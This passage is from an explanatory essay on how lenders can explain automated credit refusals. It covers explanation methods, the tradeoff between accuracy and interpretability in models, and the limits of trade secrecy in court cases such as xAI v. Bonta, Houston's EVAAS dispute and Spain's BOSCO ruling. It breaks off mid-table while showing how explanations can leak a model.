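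This helps explain an apparent disagreement between researchers about SHAP. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates it above its main rivals for accuracy. The researchers began with 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and kept the methods that at least ten of the surveys cited. ChatGPT first estimated how far each method has certain properties, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers then revised every estimate against the published literature. Three of the ten methods they scored appear below. LIME fits a simple model to random variations on the applicant's data, and DiCE searches for several different counterfactuals at once.

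| Property | SHAP | LIME | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only inputs that affected the result | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Leaves out no input that affected it | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Gives similar explanations for similar cases | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Resists manipulation | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The researchers combine such scores into a compliance score between 0 and 1 for each relevant article of the AI Act, weighting the properties that the article demands. They warn that the result does not prove compliance. The underlying scores are also expert judgments of how the methods compare, so a 5 means that a method is better than the others, not that it is flawless.

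*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* is much less favourable to SHAP, noting that its values can be unstable and may reveal nothing about how a complex model behaves. The two assessments can both be right, because SHAP can divide up Ana's 54 points correctly without showing what would happen if one of the facts were different. The lender should therefore rerun the model with the changed fact before basing advice on an attribution.

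Different explanation methods can also disagree about the same decision, as Busuioc, Curtin and Almada warned. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that popular methods often ranked the inputs differently, and that the data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between the methods. Even two runs of LIME on the same applicant can differ, because it randomly varies the applicant's data.

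A lender could also deliberately rig a model to produce misleading explanations. SHAP and LIME test a model by feeding it artificial applicants, some of whom could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that detected these artificial applicants. The models discriminated when scoring realistic applicants but not when scoring artificial ones, so the explanations pointed to harmless factors. Ana couldn't detect this from her letter, but an auditor might by comparing the explanation with the lender's decisions about real applicants.

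In 2024, Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya, Marco Huber and colleagues examined what explanations would have to achieve under several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. They found that each area requires different properties and that existing methods did not fully satisfy any of them, mainly because users can't be sure how correct an explanation is. Similar research cited in the Dutch draft found no technique complete enough for people to check the decision about them. According to the draft, companies may therefore have to add other information to what the method produces. In Ana's case, the most useful addition would be the record of the missed payment, with its date and the name of the bank that reported it.

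### Advice that stops being true

A counterfactual can also stop being correct before Ana acts on it. *We Need Explanation Cards* gives the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising her balance to $14,000. She plans to save the extra $10,000 over two years, relying on assumptions that the bank never confirmed.

She assumes that a larger balance would do at least as well (monotonicity). She also assumes that the advice will still hold when other facts have changed, for instance when she is 34. And she probably expects the bank to give similar people similar advice. Any of these assumptions can be false in a complex model. For example, the model may approve only a narrow range of balances, so that $14,000 passes and $15,000 fails.

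The proposed card would tell her which assumptions hold. For a counterfactual *x*′, the provider looks for lower and upper limits on each input within which the model always approves. The card states those limits in ordinary language. In an example based on German credit data, it advises an applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that more savings are fine, that the advice fails if the applicant opens a checking account, and that a new job or another dependant could change the result.

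The cards for Ana's two routes would be very different. With average income and residence she would score exactly 620, so losing one point elsewhere would mean another refusal. If she had not missed the payment, she would have six points to spare. A lender that sent her only the advice about income and residence would be encouraging her to plan several years around a result with no margin.

The example is a weak test of the proposal because it uses a single decision tree, which people could read for themselves. Finding reliable limits for several hundred interacting trees is harder, and the limits may be so narrow that the advice is useless. The card would at least show how narrow they are. The work of finding them would also fall to the supplier, who has the model. Without the card, Ana would have to find out by applying again. But the supplier would have to recalculate the limits whenever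 it updates the trees, and no card can guarantee that the lender will keep its cut-off at 620.

### Letting Ana ask her own questions

A card shows how far Ana can rely on the lender's explanation, but it doesn't help her if the lender has chosen the wrong explanation. Huang and Grote argue that counterfactuals are generally an inefficient way to find errors in the data, because the search finds the smallest change that reverses the decision, without any information about which facts are wrong. They propose letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model a limited number of times.

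Ana could resubmit her application without the missed payment and see that the model would approve it. From that one query, she would learn that the error decided the outcome, which is what she needs for a complaint. She could also test whether the model penalised her age or neighbourhood. The limit on queries addresses the lender's worry that applicants will experiment until they find a combination that passes, or that a competitor will use thousands of queries to copy the model.

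This works only if Ana knows what to ask, and she won't think of removing the missed payment if she has never heard of it. The lender should therefore send the explanation together with the data it used, which Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to anyway. Even then, she still has to find the error herself, as Huang and Grote acknowledge. Somebody who is ill, busy or unused to official letters may never run the query, so the lender should also check for common errors before it confirms a refusal.

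### Reasons that the law accepts

An explanation can be accurate, stable and complete, and still describe an unlawful decision. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski argues that lawyers should therefore ask for justification. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). Attributions and counterfactuals belong to the context of discovery. A refused applicant also needs to know why the law allows the lender to refuse her on those grounds. Górski bases this on an analysis of EU law and on experience of building explainable systems, not on an experiment with borrowers.

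According to SHAP, Ana's length of residence lowered her score by 10 points. If she objects, the lender will answer that people who move often default more. But under Article 18(3) of the credit directive, the lender must assess her on relevant and accurate information about her income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and that information must be necessary and proportionate. Whether ten months at an address counts as an economic circumstance is a legal question, and showing that it helps to predict defaults does not settle it. Winning the point would raise Ana's score only to 606, which is still too low, but it would change the decision for an applicant on 612 with the same penalty.

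A justification can be a rationalisation, because a competent lawyer could write respectable grounds for almost any refusal, however the model reached it. Górski responds by reading the right to explanation broadly enough to include both the technical account and the legal reasons. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment supports including at least the technical account, because it requires the company to explain what it actually applied. The lender's lawyers should therefore start from the engineers' account of the decision, and tell the lender to change the model if they can't defend how the decision was made.

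Some philosophers, whose objections Huang and Grote summarise, think that all this holds software to a higher standard than people. Nobody can inspect a loan officer's motives, and the officer may invent respectable reasons afterwards. That is true, but it is mostly a reason to expect more of loan officers. A fault in the trees can also affect more people than a prejudiced officer can, because it can reach any of the lender's 10,000 applicants a year, not only those who come to one desk.

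### Judging an explanation

Taking all this into account, the lender could write to Ana as follows:

> We refused your application because your score was 24 points too low. According to our records, you missed a payment to [bank] on 14 March. Compared with our average applicant, you lost 30 points for the missed payment, 14 for your income and 10 for having lived at your address for only ten months. Without the missed payment, we would have approved the loan. We have attached the data we used. If you tell us that any of it is wrong, an employee who can change the decision will look at your case again.

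The letter gives the shortfall without publishing the cut-off, and it starts with the fact that Ana is best able to check. Anyone who has to write, receive or assess such a letter can test it with these questions:

1. **Does it explain this decision?** A description that would fit every applicant is only the general explanation. The lender must also have used the version of the trees, the data and the cut-off that applied on the day it refused Ana.
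2. **Can she check the facts?** "Missed payment on 14 March" is something she can disprove. "Adverse payment behaviour" isn't.
3. **Has anyone rerun the model?** If the letter states that she would have passed without the missed payment, someone should have removed it and seen 626.
4. **What other true explanations were available?** The lender should record which ones it found and why it chose this one. If it left out facts because Ana can't change them, it should put them back.
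5. **Compared with whom?** Points mean nothing until the letter names the comparison group.
6. **How long does the advice hold?** If Ana would pass by a single point, or only if nothing else in her life changed, she should know before she makes plans.
7. **Does the law allow these grounds?** The lender should be able to defend each factor in the letter, including the ones that cost Ana only a few points.
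8. **Has the lender held anything back?** If so, it should tell her that the explanation is incomplete and why, and that she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

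## What explainability costs in accuracy

A lender that used a scorecard could answer most of those questions by reading the card. The usual objection is that simple models predict less accurately, so the lender would write clear letters but make more bad loans. People often confuse this objection with the claim that explaining a complex model makes it less accurate.

### Explaining a model leaves its predictions alone

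The supplier can run SHAP after the trees have scored Ana, so her score stays at 596 and the trees catch as many future defaulters as before. *Improving Explanations* (2026) notes that post-hoc methods don't affect a model's accuracy, though they may misdescribe how it works.

Explanations do take computing time. With 40 inputs, SHAP has 2^40 combinations to consider, or about 1.1 trillion. Programs use shortcuts, including fast ones for decision trees, but *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the common free software still copes badly with large volumes of data. A lender with a month to answer Ana can wait for a detailed explanation, but delay matters most in emergencies. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist reading a stroke patient's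 scan, who has no time for one.

Explanations may improve decisions. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can make doctors and software more accurate together. A lender risks losing accuracy only if it replaces its tree-based model with one people can read.

### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks organisations should replace black-box models with interpretable ones wherever the stakes are high. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim is mainly about structured data, such as tables with columns for income or missed payments. Rudin argues that simple models often predict as well as complex ones on such data, provided it is properly prepared.

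Rudin also rejects keeping the black box and explaining it, arguing that "explanations must be wrong" because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. Complexity also leads to clerical errors. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will be arrested again, needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms (1 − 0.99^130) contain at least one error. On records from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS.

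People who can read a model can also help improve it. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, switching algorithms on a fixed dataset changed performance by at most 1%. The power engineers could read the simple models, and their comments exposed faults in the data. Correcting those faults helped far more than switching algorithms had.

Rudin suggested banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would require companies that introduce a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. The AI Act contains neither rule.

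### The asthma rule

The best-known evidence for Rudin's side comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum of the patient's data. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

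Another system in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule would have sent these people home without that care.

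Nobody saw the rule that asthma was protective in the neural network, but the researchers assumed the network had learned it from the same records. They could have fixed that error, for instance by retraining the network without the asthma input, but they could not know what else it had got wrong. They therefore decided to go ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could correct that by changing a single weight.

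Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's data with a generalised additive model, which learns a curve for each input showing how risk changes with it, then adds the curves up. Theirs also included terms for ten pairs of inputs. On 14,199 patients it had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees, and it roughly matched the old neural network. The curves again showed the asthma effect, and similar effects for chest pain and chronic lung disease. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a conference talk, the researchers now believe the neural network had also learned the chest pain pattern, without anyone noticing.

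### London's reply

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has good reason to accept treatments that work before anyone knows why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. London concludes that doctors should judge a model by how well it performs in tests, since a less accurate model can miss diseases that a better one would find.

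Critics of interpretability have called the preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box. This gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems, since a more accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it.

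London also reads the asthma case differently, arguing that the pneumonia model correctly predicted who would die given the usual care. It was wrong only about who would die without that care, which nobody had trained it to predict. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, agrees that the model suits health insurers and that it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

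The comparison with drugs gives black boxes only limited support. In a drug trial, researchers give patients the drug and see what happens, so they can discover that it is harmful even if the theory behind it is wrong. A test on old hospital records could not have exposed the asthma rule, because the test records contained the same pattern as the training records. London accepts this and asks for trials in real clinical use. There is a strong case for using an opaque model that has passed such a trial. If an organisation has only old records, reading the model is one of the few ways to find a fault like the asthma rule.

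London's argument also relies on a shared interest that lending lacks. Patient and doctor both want a correct diagnosis, and the patient benefits directly from accuracy. The lender makes money by refusing everyone whose default risk is above 9%, including the many who would have repaid. Ana is entitled to reasons because her interests differ from the lender's.

### Why many models fit equally well

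Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman named the "Rashomon effect" in 2001. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the effect on data that the American credit-scoring company FICO released for a 2018 competition. The organisers had told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, because they did not expect an interpretable model to do as well.

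Seven kinds of model predicted default with accuracies between 70% and 74%. Boosted trees reached 72.3%, logistic regression 73.1% and a readable additive model 73.8%, but these differences are too small to rank the models reliably. A single decision tree with seven end points reached about 72%. The models relied on different information, however. Scrambling the column containing an outside risk estimate raised the error of the boosted trees by 18% and of logistic regression by 2%. Scrambling the share of available credit that borrowers had used raised the error of the boosted trees by 3% and of logistic regression by 23%.

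Chance is a large part of the reason simple models can predict as well as complex ones. Suppose 100 applicants have exactly the same records as Ana, and 20 of them will default because of an illness or a lost job that nobody could predict from those records. Any model has to give all 100 the same score, so a model with several hundred trees can't separate them any better than a scorecard can. A complex model can memorise which past borrowers defaulted, but that doesn't help it predict which new ones will. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) connects this randomness, which statisticians call noise, to the success of simple models. The noisier the data, the more easily a complex model memorises chance outcomes, and the more its developers gain by restricting it to simpler forms.

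*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) formalizes the argument. Let *L*(*f*) be the error of a model *f*, and *f** the best model available. The good models are those with *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f**) + *ε*, where *ε* is a small tolerance. Assume that every complex model has a simple one within a distance *δ* of it. If the good models include some complex model and everything within *δ* of it, they must also include a simple model. This is more likely when there are more good models.

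The argument fails if there is little noise. The correct label for a photograph of a chair is always "chair", so extra complexity keeps improving accuracy and few models come close to the best. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives this as the reason that complex neural networks dominate work on images and language. The argument also fails if the simple models are too rigid to come close to the complex ones. A plain linear model has to change its predicted risk by the same amount for every year of age, even if the real risk falls steeply until 30 and then levels off.

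Even when a good simple model exists, finding it can be hard. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms on the data first. If they all perform similarly, a simple model that matches them may well exist.

Two models with the same error rate can produce different decisions about Ana, with different explanations, because they rely on different facts. A lender that picks one because it is easier to understand also changes which applicants it refuses.

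### What the measurements show

The largest recent comparison, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), tested interpretable methods on 216 real datasets but included no black-box models, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model instead. It tested nine methods on 137 datasets where the task was to predict a quantity, and seven on 79 where the task was to choose between two classes. Some methods appear in both groups. The researchers trained each model on half the data, tuned it on a quarter and tested it on the rest, rotating the data four times.

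The comparison does help in choosing among readable models. Explainable boosting machines, additive models of the kind that Caruana used on pneumonia, performed best in both groups. For tasks with two classes, such as default or repayment, their lead was slight and most of the other methods overlapped. The researchers could not predict which method would perform best from a dataset's size, balance or other features, so a lender has to try several. Methods that search for the smallest accurate decision tree took about 100 times longer to train than ordinary tree methods. The wait is inconvenient for a data scientist, but it costs little compared with a year of bad loans.

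*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) has a smaller table that does compare readable models with black boxes, using macro F1 on seven datasets. For each class, F1 combines the share of its members that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. Macro F1, which has a maximum of 1, averages the classes equally, so a model can't score well by ignoring a rare one.

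| What the model predicts | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Boosted trees (XGBoost) | Gap to the better readable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| Whether a bank customer will leave | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| Whether income exceeds a threshold | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Whether an email is spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
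| How acceptable a car is | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| Type of forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
| Phase of a hand gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

On the credit data, the accuracy gap is so small that it may be chance, since the dataset has only 1,000 loans. On the gesture data, it is very large. On the car data, it depends heavily on which readable model one picks. Logistic regression does badly, but a decision tree comes close to the black box because the ratings follow fixed rules with no noise. A tree can represent such rules better than the weighted sum used in logistic regression, which can't capture them.

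Elhadri and colleagues were promoting their own method, a neural network they call fully interpretable. It scored 0.634 on gestures, almost closing the gap. But to understand one of its credit decisions, a reader has to go through an average of 19 rules with about three conditions each. Ana would probably not call that readable, though the point is debatable.

Other results on tabular data also vary. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 and the best competitor, a large pretrained neural network, scored 0.8440. The explainable model took a tenth of a second to assess 88,413 people, while the neural network took 19 minutes. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) found that point scores people can add up by hand came close to carefully tuned boosted trees on many tasks. But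 *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods on several credit datasets, in which models that combine many smaller ones consistently gained 3 to 5 points of AUC (0.03 to 0.05). The FICO result may therefore not hold for another lender, particularly as FICO's data seems to cover an unusually risky group of borrowers.

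All these measurements use tabular data. Even the spam dataset contains word and character counts rather than the emails themselves. For images, Rudin describes networks that identify a bird by matching parts of the picture, such as the throat, to parts of training pictures. She reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. A user can see which parts the network matched but can't follow how it judged them similar. None of these studies offers a readable model for free text that could do the work of the lender's chatbot.

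### The lender's €110,000

Suppose the lender tests both models on its 10,000 applicants and has each refuse 2,000.

| | Trees | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Future defaulters refused | 620 | 600 |
| Good customers refused | 1,380 | 1,400 |
| Defaults among the 8,000 loans made | 380 | 400 |
| Correct decisions | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| Annual result | €1.91 million | €1.80 million |

The scorecard lets through 20 more defaults, which cost €100,000, and turns away 20 more good customers, who would have brought in €10,000. The difference is €110,000 a year, although the two models differ by only 0.4 percentage points in accuracy. A benchmark score would not show this, because it counts a default and a lost customer equally, although a default costs ten times as much. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) accounts for such costs by choosing a scorecard's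 points to maximise the net benefit of the decisions, and tests the method on consumer credit data.

To make up the difference, the scorecard would have to help the lender find and correct errors. It breaks even when 5,000*a* + 500*b* reaches 110,000, where *a* is the number of additional defaults the corrections prevent each year and *b* is the number of additional good customers they let the lender approve. Preventing 22 defaults would be enough, as would preventing 15 defaults and approving 70 good customers. If the corrections prevented no defaults, the lender would have to approve 220 more good customers a year, almost one in six of the 1,400 the scorecard wrongly refuses.

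The only errors that count are those the lender would have missed with the trees. The payment that Ana's bank recorded against the wrong customer doesn't count, because a decent letter would expose it under either model. A fault in the model itself might. Suppose the lender used to require a parent's guarantee for loans to students, and the parents paid whenever the students couldn't. The lender has since dropped the requirement, but its records would still show students as excellent borrowers. A loan officer who saw "student: +25 points" on a scorecard might remember the old rule and object. In the trees, the same effect could be scattered over hundreds of branches. If removing those points led the lender to refuse 20 students who would have defaulted, instead of 20 good customers, it would gain €110,000. The supplier's engineers could find the fault in the trees by running invented student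 applications through them, but they would first have to suspect it.

The €110,000 annual gap is uncertain. If the trees catch 120 defaulters that the scorecard misses, and the scorecard catches 100 that the trees miss, the standard deviation of the difference is about √220, or 15, so a difference of 20 in a single year could easily be luck. Because the lender never learns how refused applicants would have fared, measuring the gap would take a trial like London's, in which the lender made loans to a random sample of them. With 31% of the trees' refusals defaulting, each loan would lose €1,205 on average, and 100 of them would cost more than the annual gap.

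The sum also counts only the lender's money. It treats a wrongly refused customer as €500 of lost profit, whatever the loan meant to her, and ignores the harm to the 20 extra borrowers who take on debts they can't repay. Counting these harms would strengthen the case for the trees. In the scorecard's favour, all 2,000 refused applicants would get reasons taken directly from its calculation, at €55 each. The sum also leaves out the trees' licence fee, the cost of producing and checking their explanations, and the risk that the data protection authority will find those explanations inadequate. A good scorecard also costs money to build, because it takes skilled analysts.

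The lender also has readable options other than a plain scorecard. If an additive model caught 615 defaulters, the gap would shrink to €27,500, and correctly refusing five students instead of five good customers would cover it. Before adopting a black box, the lender should therefore voluntarily run the tests that Rudin's milder proposal would require, comparing several kinds of readable model on the same past applicants, with the results in euros.

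## How to judge a claim of trade secrecy

Whichever model the lender chooses, the supplier may refuse to show how it works, claiming that this is a trade secret. That claim may be valid for only some parts of the system.

### What the law protects

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects information if people in the relevant trade don't generally know it and can't easily get it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act, passed the same year, similarly requires that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and that the information has independent economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

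Under both definitions, the information's value has to come from its secrecy. It is very useful for the lender to know that people with unpaid debts default more often, but every other lender knows this too, so it is not a trade secret. A particular combination of familiar facts can still qualify. Everyone in banking knows that income matters, but only the supplier knows exactly how its trees combine income with 39 other inputs.

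The protection is narrower than many companies imply. It stops a competitor from bribing one of the supplier's engineers, but not from developing the same model independently. In the EU, a competitor may also take apart and test a product it has lawfully acquired, unless a contract or other legal duty forbids it. The directive also leaves in place any law that requires companies to disclose information to the public or to authorities in the public interest. Trade secrecy alone therefore does not settle whether Ana, a court or a supervisor may see the trees.

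### Three reasons for withholding

Companies and governments often use "trade secret" or "intellectual property" to cover three separate worries. A competitor might copy the system without paying to develop it. An attacker might use the information to break in, for instance by learning which server holds applicants' bank statements. Applicants might tailor their forms to the model, which is usually called gaming.

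These worries call for different precautions. If the supplier fears competitors, it can show the trees to an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement. If it fears attackers, it can remove server addresses and passwords and disclose the rest. A confidentiality agreement with Ana would do little to prevent gaming, because she may apply again herself. A company that gives all three reasons should have to say which one applies to each item.

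Copyright is a weak reason for secrecy. It restricts copying, and most copyrighted works, such as novels, are on sale to anyone who wants to read them.

### Naming the secret: xAI against California

Anyone testing a claim should first ask the company to name the exact item it wants to withhold. They can then ask whether the item is secret and valuable, why the requester needs it, and whether a lesser disclosure, such as a summary, a redacted copy, an inspection by an expert or a closed court hearing, would meet that need. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had difficulty with the first step.

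California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the datasets' sources and size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. The law applies to models released since January 2022. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and the next day posted a short summary that it said revealed no secrets.

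In its challenge to California's training data transparency law, xAI argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to *xAI v. Bonta* (Simpson, 2026). The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has accepted that trade secrets can be property. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) adds that the law's reach back to 2022 could help xAI, because companies built the earlier models before they knew they would have to describe the data.

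On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but xAI had written mostly about AI companies in general. PPC Land (2026) reports that xAI conceded that many companies' datasets overlap. xAI never alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Describing a secret in a public complaint would reveal it, but American courts can let parties file such details under seal.

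xAI also argued that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which the state can regulate more freely, because they help people choose between products. The state must still show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. On this claim xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, but an injunction requires a likelihood. Its complaint that the law is too vague did no better. It objected that the law does not define "dataset", a word it had used throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

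The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The lower court has paused its proceedings, and developers must still publish their summaries. xAI told the judges that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California answered that xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

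In a brief supporting California, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label. The comparison works for the kinds of data a developer used but less well for the sources of that data, because a food company has to list the sugar in a biscuit and usually doesn't have to name the sugar's supplier.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries of their training data without suing. As Sokhansanj points out, if the state accepts these summaries, xAI would have to show that its own would reveal more than theirs. OpenAI's summary covers all its systems together and names only broad sources, such as public material, partnerships and users. If this is enough, complying with the law would expose few secrets, but an illustrator who reads such a summary won't learn whether a model was trained on her drawings.

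### What the recipient needs: Loomis and Houston

Two older American cases were about what a person must see to challenge a score. In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge had a report from COMPAS that rated Loomis a high risk, and sentenced him to six years in prison. The company behind COMPAS refused to reveal how it weighted its inputs, calling this a trade secret, so Loomis argued that he couldn't check whether the score was accurate.

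Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the facts in the report, which came from public records and his own answers, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also ruled that a score must not determine a sentence, and that judges must receive a written warning about the program's limits, including its secrecy.

Houston's school district used a program called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The program estimated how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results. Mistyped data or a fault in the code could make a score wrong, but the program's maker, the software company SAS, kept the formulas and code secret, and the district did not check the scores. In May 2017 a federal court let the teachers' constitutional claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right.

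The Houston court better understood what can go wrong. Loomis could have found a false entry in his criminal record, but checking the record would not have exposed a mistake in the formula. The Houston judge also saw no need to make SAS reveal its secret. If a public body can't treat people fairly while using a secret algorithm, it can stop using the algorithm. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

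Neither case binds a private lender in Europe, but the Houston remedy applies well to such a lender. If the supplier won't release enough information for the lender to explain why it refuses loans, the lender can buy another model.

### Spain's order to release BOSCO

In Houston a private company owned the secret, whereas the Spanish government itself owned BOSCO, the program it wanted to hide. BOSCO tells electricity companies whether a customer qualifies for a discount meant for vulnerable households. Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that monitors public bodies, heard from people whom the program had wrongly rejected. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* describes one of them, a retired widow who qualified even if her income was over the limit.

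El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo* describes Civio's 2018 request to the responsible ministry for BOSCO's technical specifications, test results, source code and anything else that would show how it worked. In 2019 Spain's transparency council granted access to the documentation and tests but not the code, which it regarded as protected intellectual property. Two courts agreed and added that publishing the code would endanger security.

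In September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned these decisions. Its judgment, Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), requires weighing the interests on both sides, which the lower courts had not done. The case for disclosure was that BOSCO made its decisions automatically and without giving reasons, and that one error in it could deprive thousands of people of the discount. Against disclosure, the government cited only a possible risk to its intellectual property and didn't explain what harm would result. The court also thought intellectual property protection weaker for a program that belongs to the state and isn't for sale.

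The government's security expert claimed that publishing any source code creates vulnerabilities. The court saw that this argument would justify refusing every request for code. It accepted that publication can bring risks, but said developers can generally foresee them and design for them. It added that outside experts may find flaws the government has missed. The code also contained no personal data about applicants.

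The transparency council's compromise, which covered the specification but not the code, fell short of what Civio needed. A specification shows what a program is supposed to do, but Civio suspected that BOSCO was doing something else. Reading the code is the most direct way to find out.

Civio won its case but still didn't have the code at the end of 2025, according to its management report for that year. Vink (2026) reports in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that by August 2026 Civio was preparing new requests based on the judgment, aimed at algorithms in social security and public employment services.

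The judgment applies only in Spain, and FSFE notes that a request for the code of the Dutch parliament's video app failed. Ana's lender also has a stronger case than the ministry did, because its supplier is a private company that sells the trees, and freedom-of-information law covers neither the lender nor the supplier. But the court's objection to sweeping security claims would be just as reasonable against a private company.

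### How far should secrecy give way?

Companies have serious arguments for strong protection. Patents often don't cover algorithms, so secrecy may be the only thing that stops a competitor from copying years of work. Publication also can't be undone. If xAI published its sources and a court later struck down the law that required it to, its rivals would still know them.

The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued in 2018 that American courts should not give trade secrets special protection from criminal defendants. When two companies sue each other, courts routinely let each side's experts examine the other's secrets under an order that forbids them to use or pass on what they learn. A defendant does not compete with the software company, so it is hard to see why they should get less access than a business rival would.

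This is a strong argument for disclosure to experts in a court case, but a weaker one for confidential disclosure to everyone a system affects. If the lender gave the trees in confidence to all 2,000 people it refuses each year, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them, the probability of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^2,000, or about 86%. It therefore makes sense that, under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, an authority or court examines the disputed material and decides how much the applicant may see. Recital 63 of the GDPR adds that protecting trade secrets must not result in refusing a person all information.

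Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in 2017 that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. They suggested using a method from cryptography. The lender would publish a short code, calculated from the file of trees, before scoring anyone. Nobody could work backwards from the code to the trees, but changing a single number in the file would change the code. An auditor could later confirm that the file it was inspecting was the one the lender had used to score Ana in May. More advanced techniques could prove to Ana that her score came from that file without showing the file to anyone, though they take a lot of computing for large models. The auditor would still have to test whether the trees were fair.

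### How explanations can leak a model

A lender that never publishes its model may still reveal it through scores and explanations. Suppose another lender uses a scorecard with only three inputs. Its score is *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃, where the *x*s are an applicant's monthly income in hundreds of euros, years in the same job and missed payments. A competitor who wants to copy it has to find four numbers, the three weights and the constant *b*, so four suitably chosen applications are enough:

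| Monthly income | Years in job | Missed payments | Score | What the competitor learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2,000 | 0 | 0 | 580 | A starting point |
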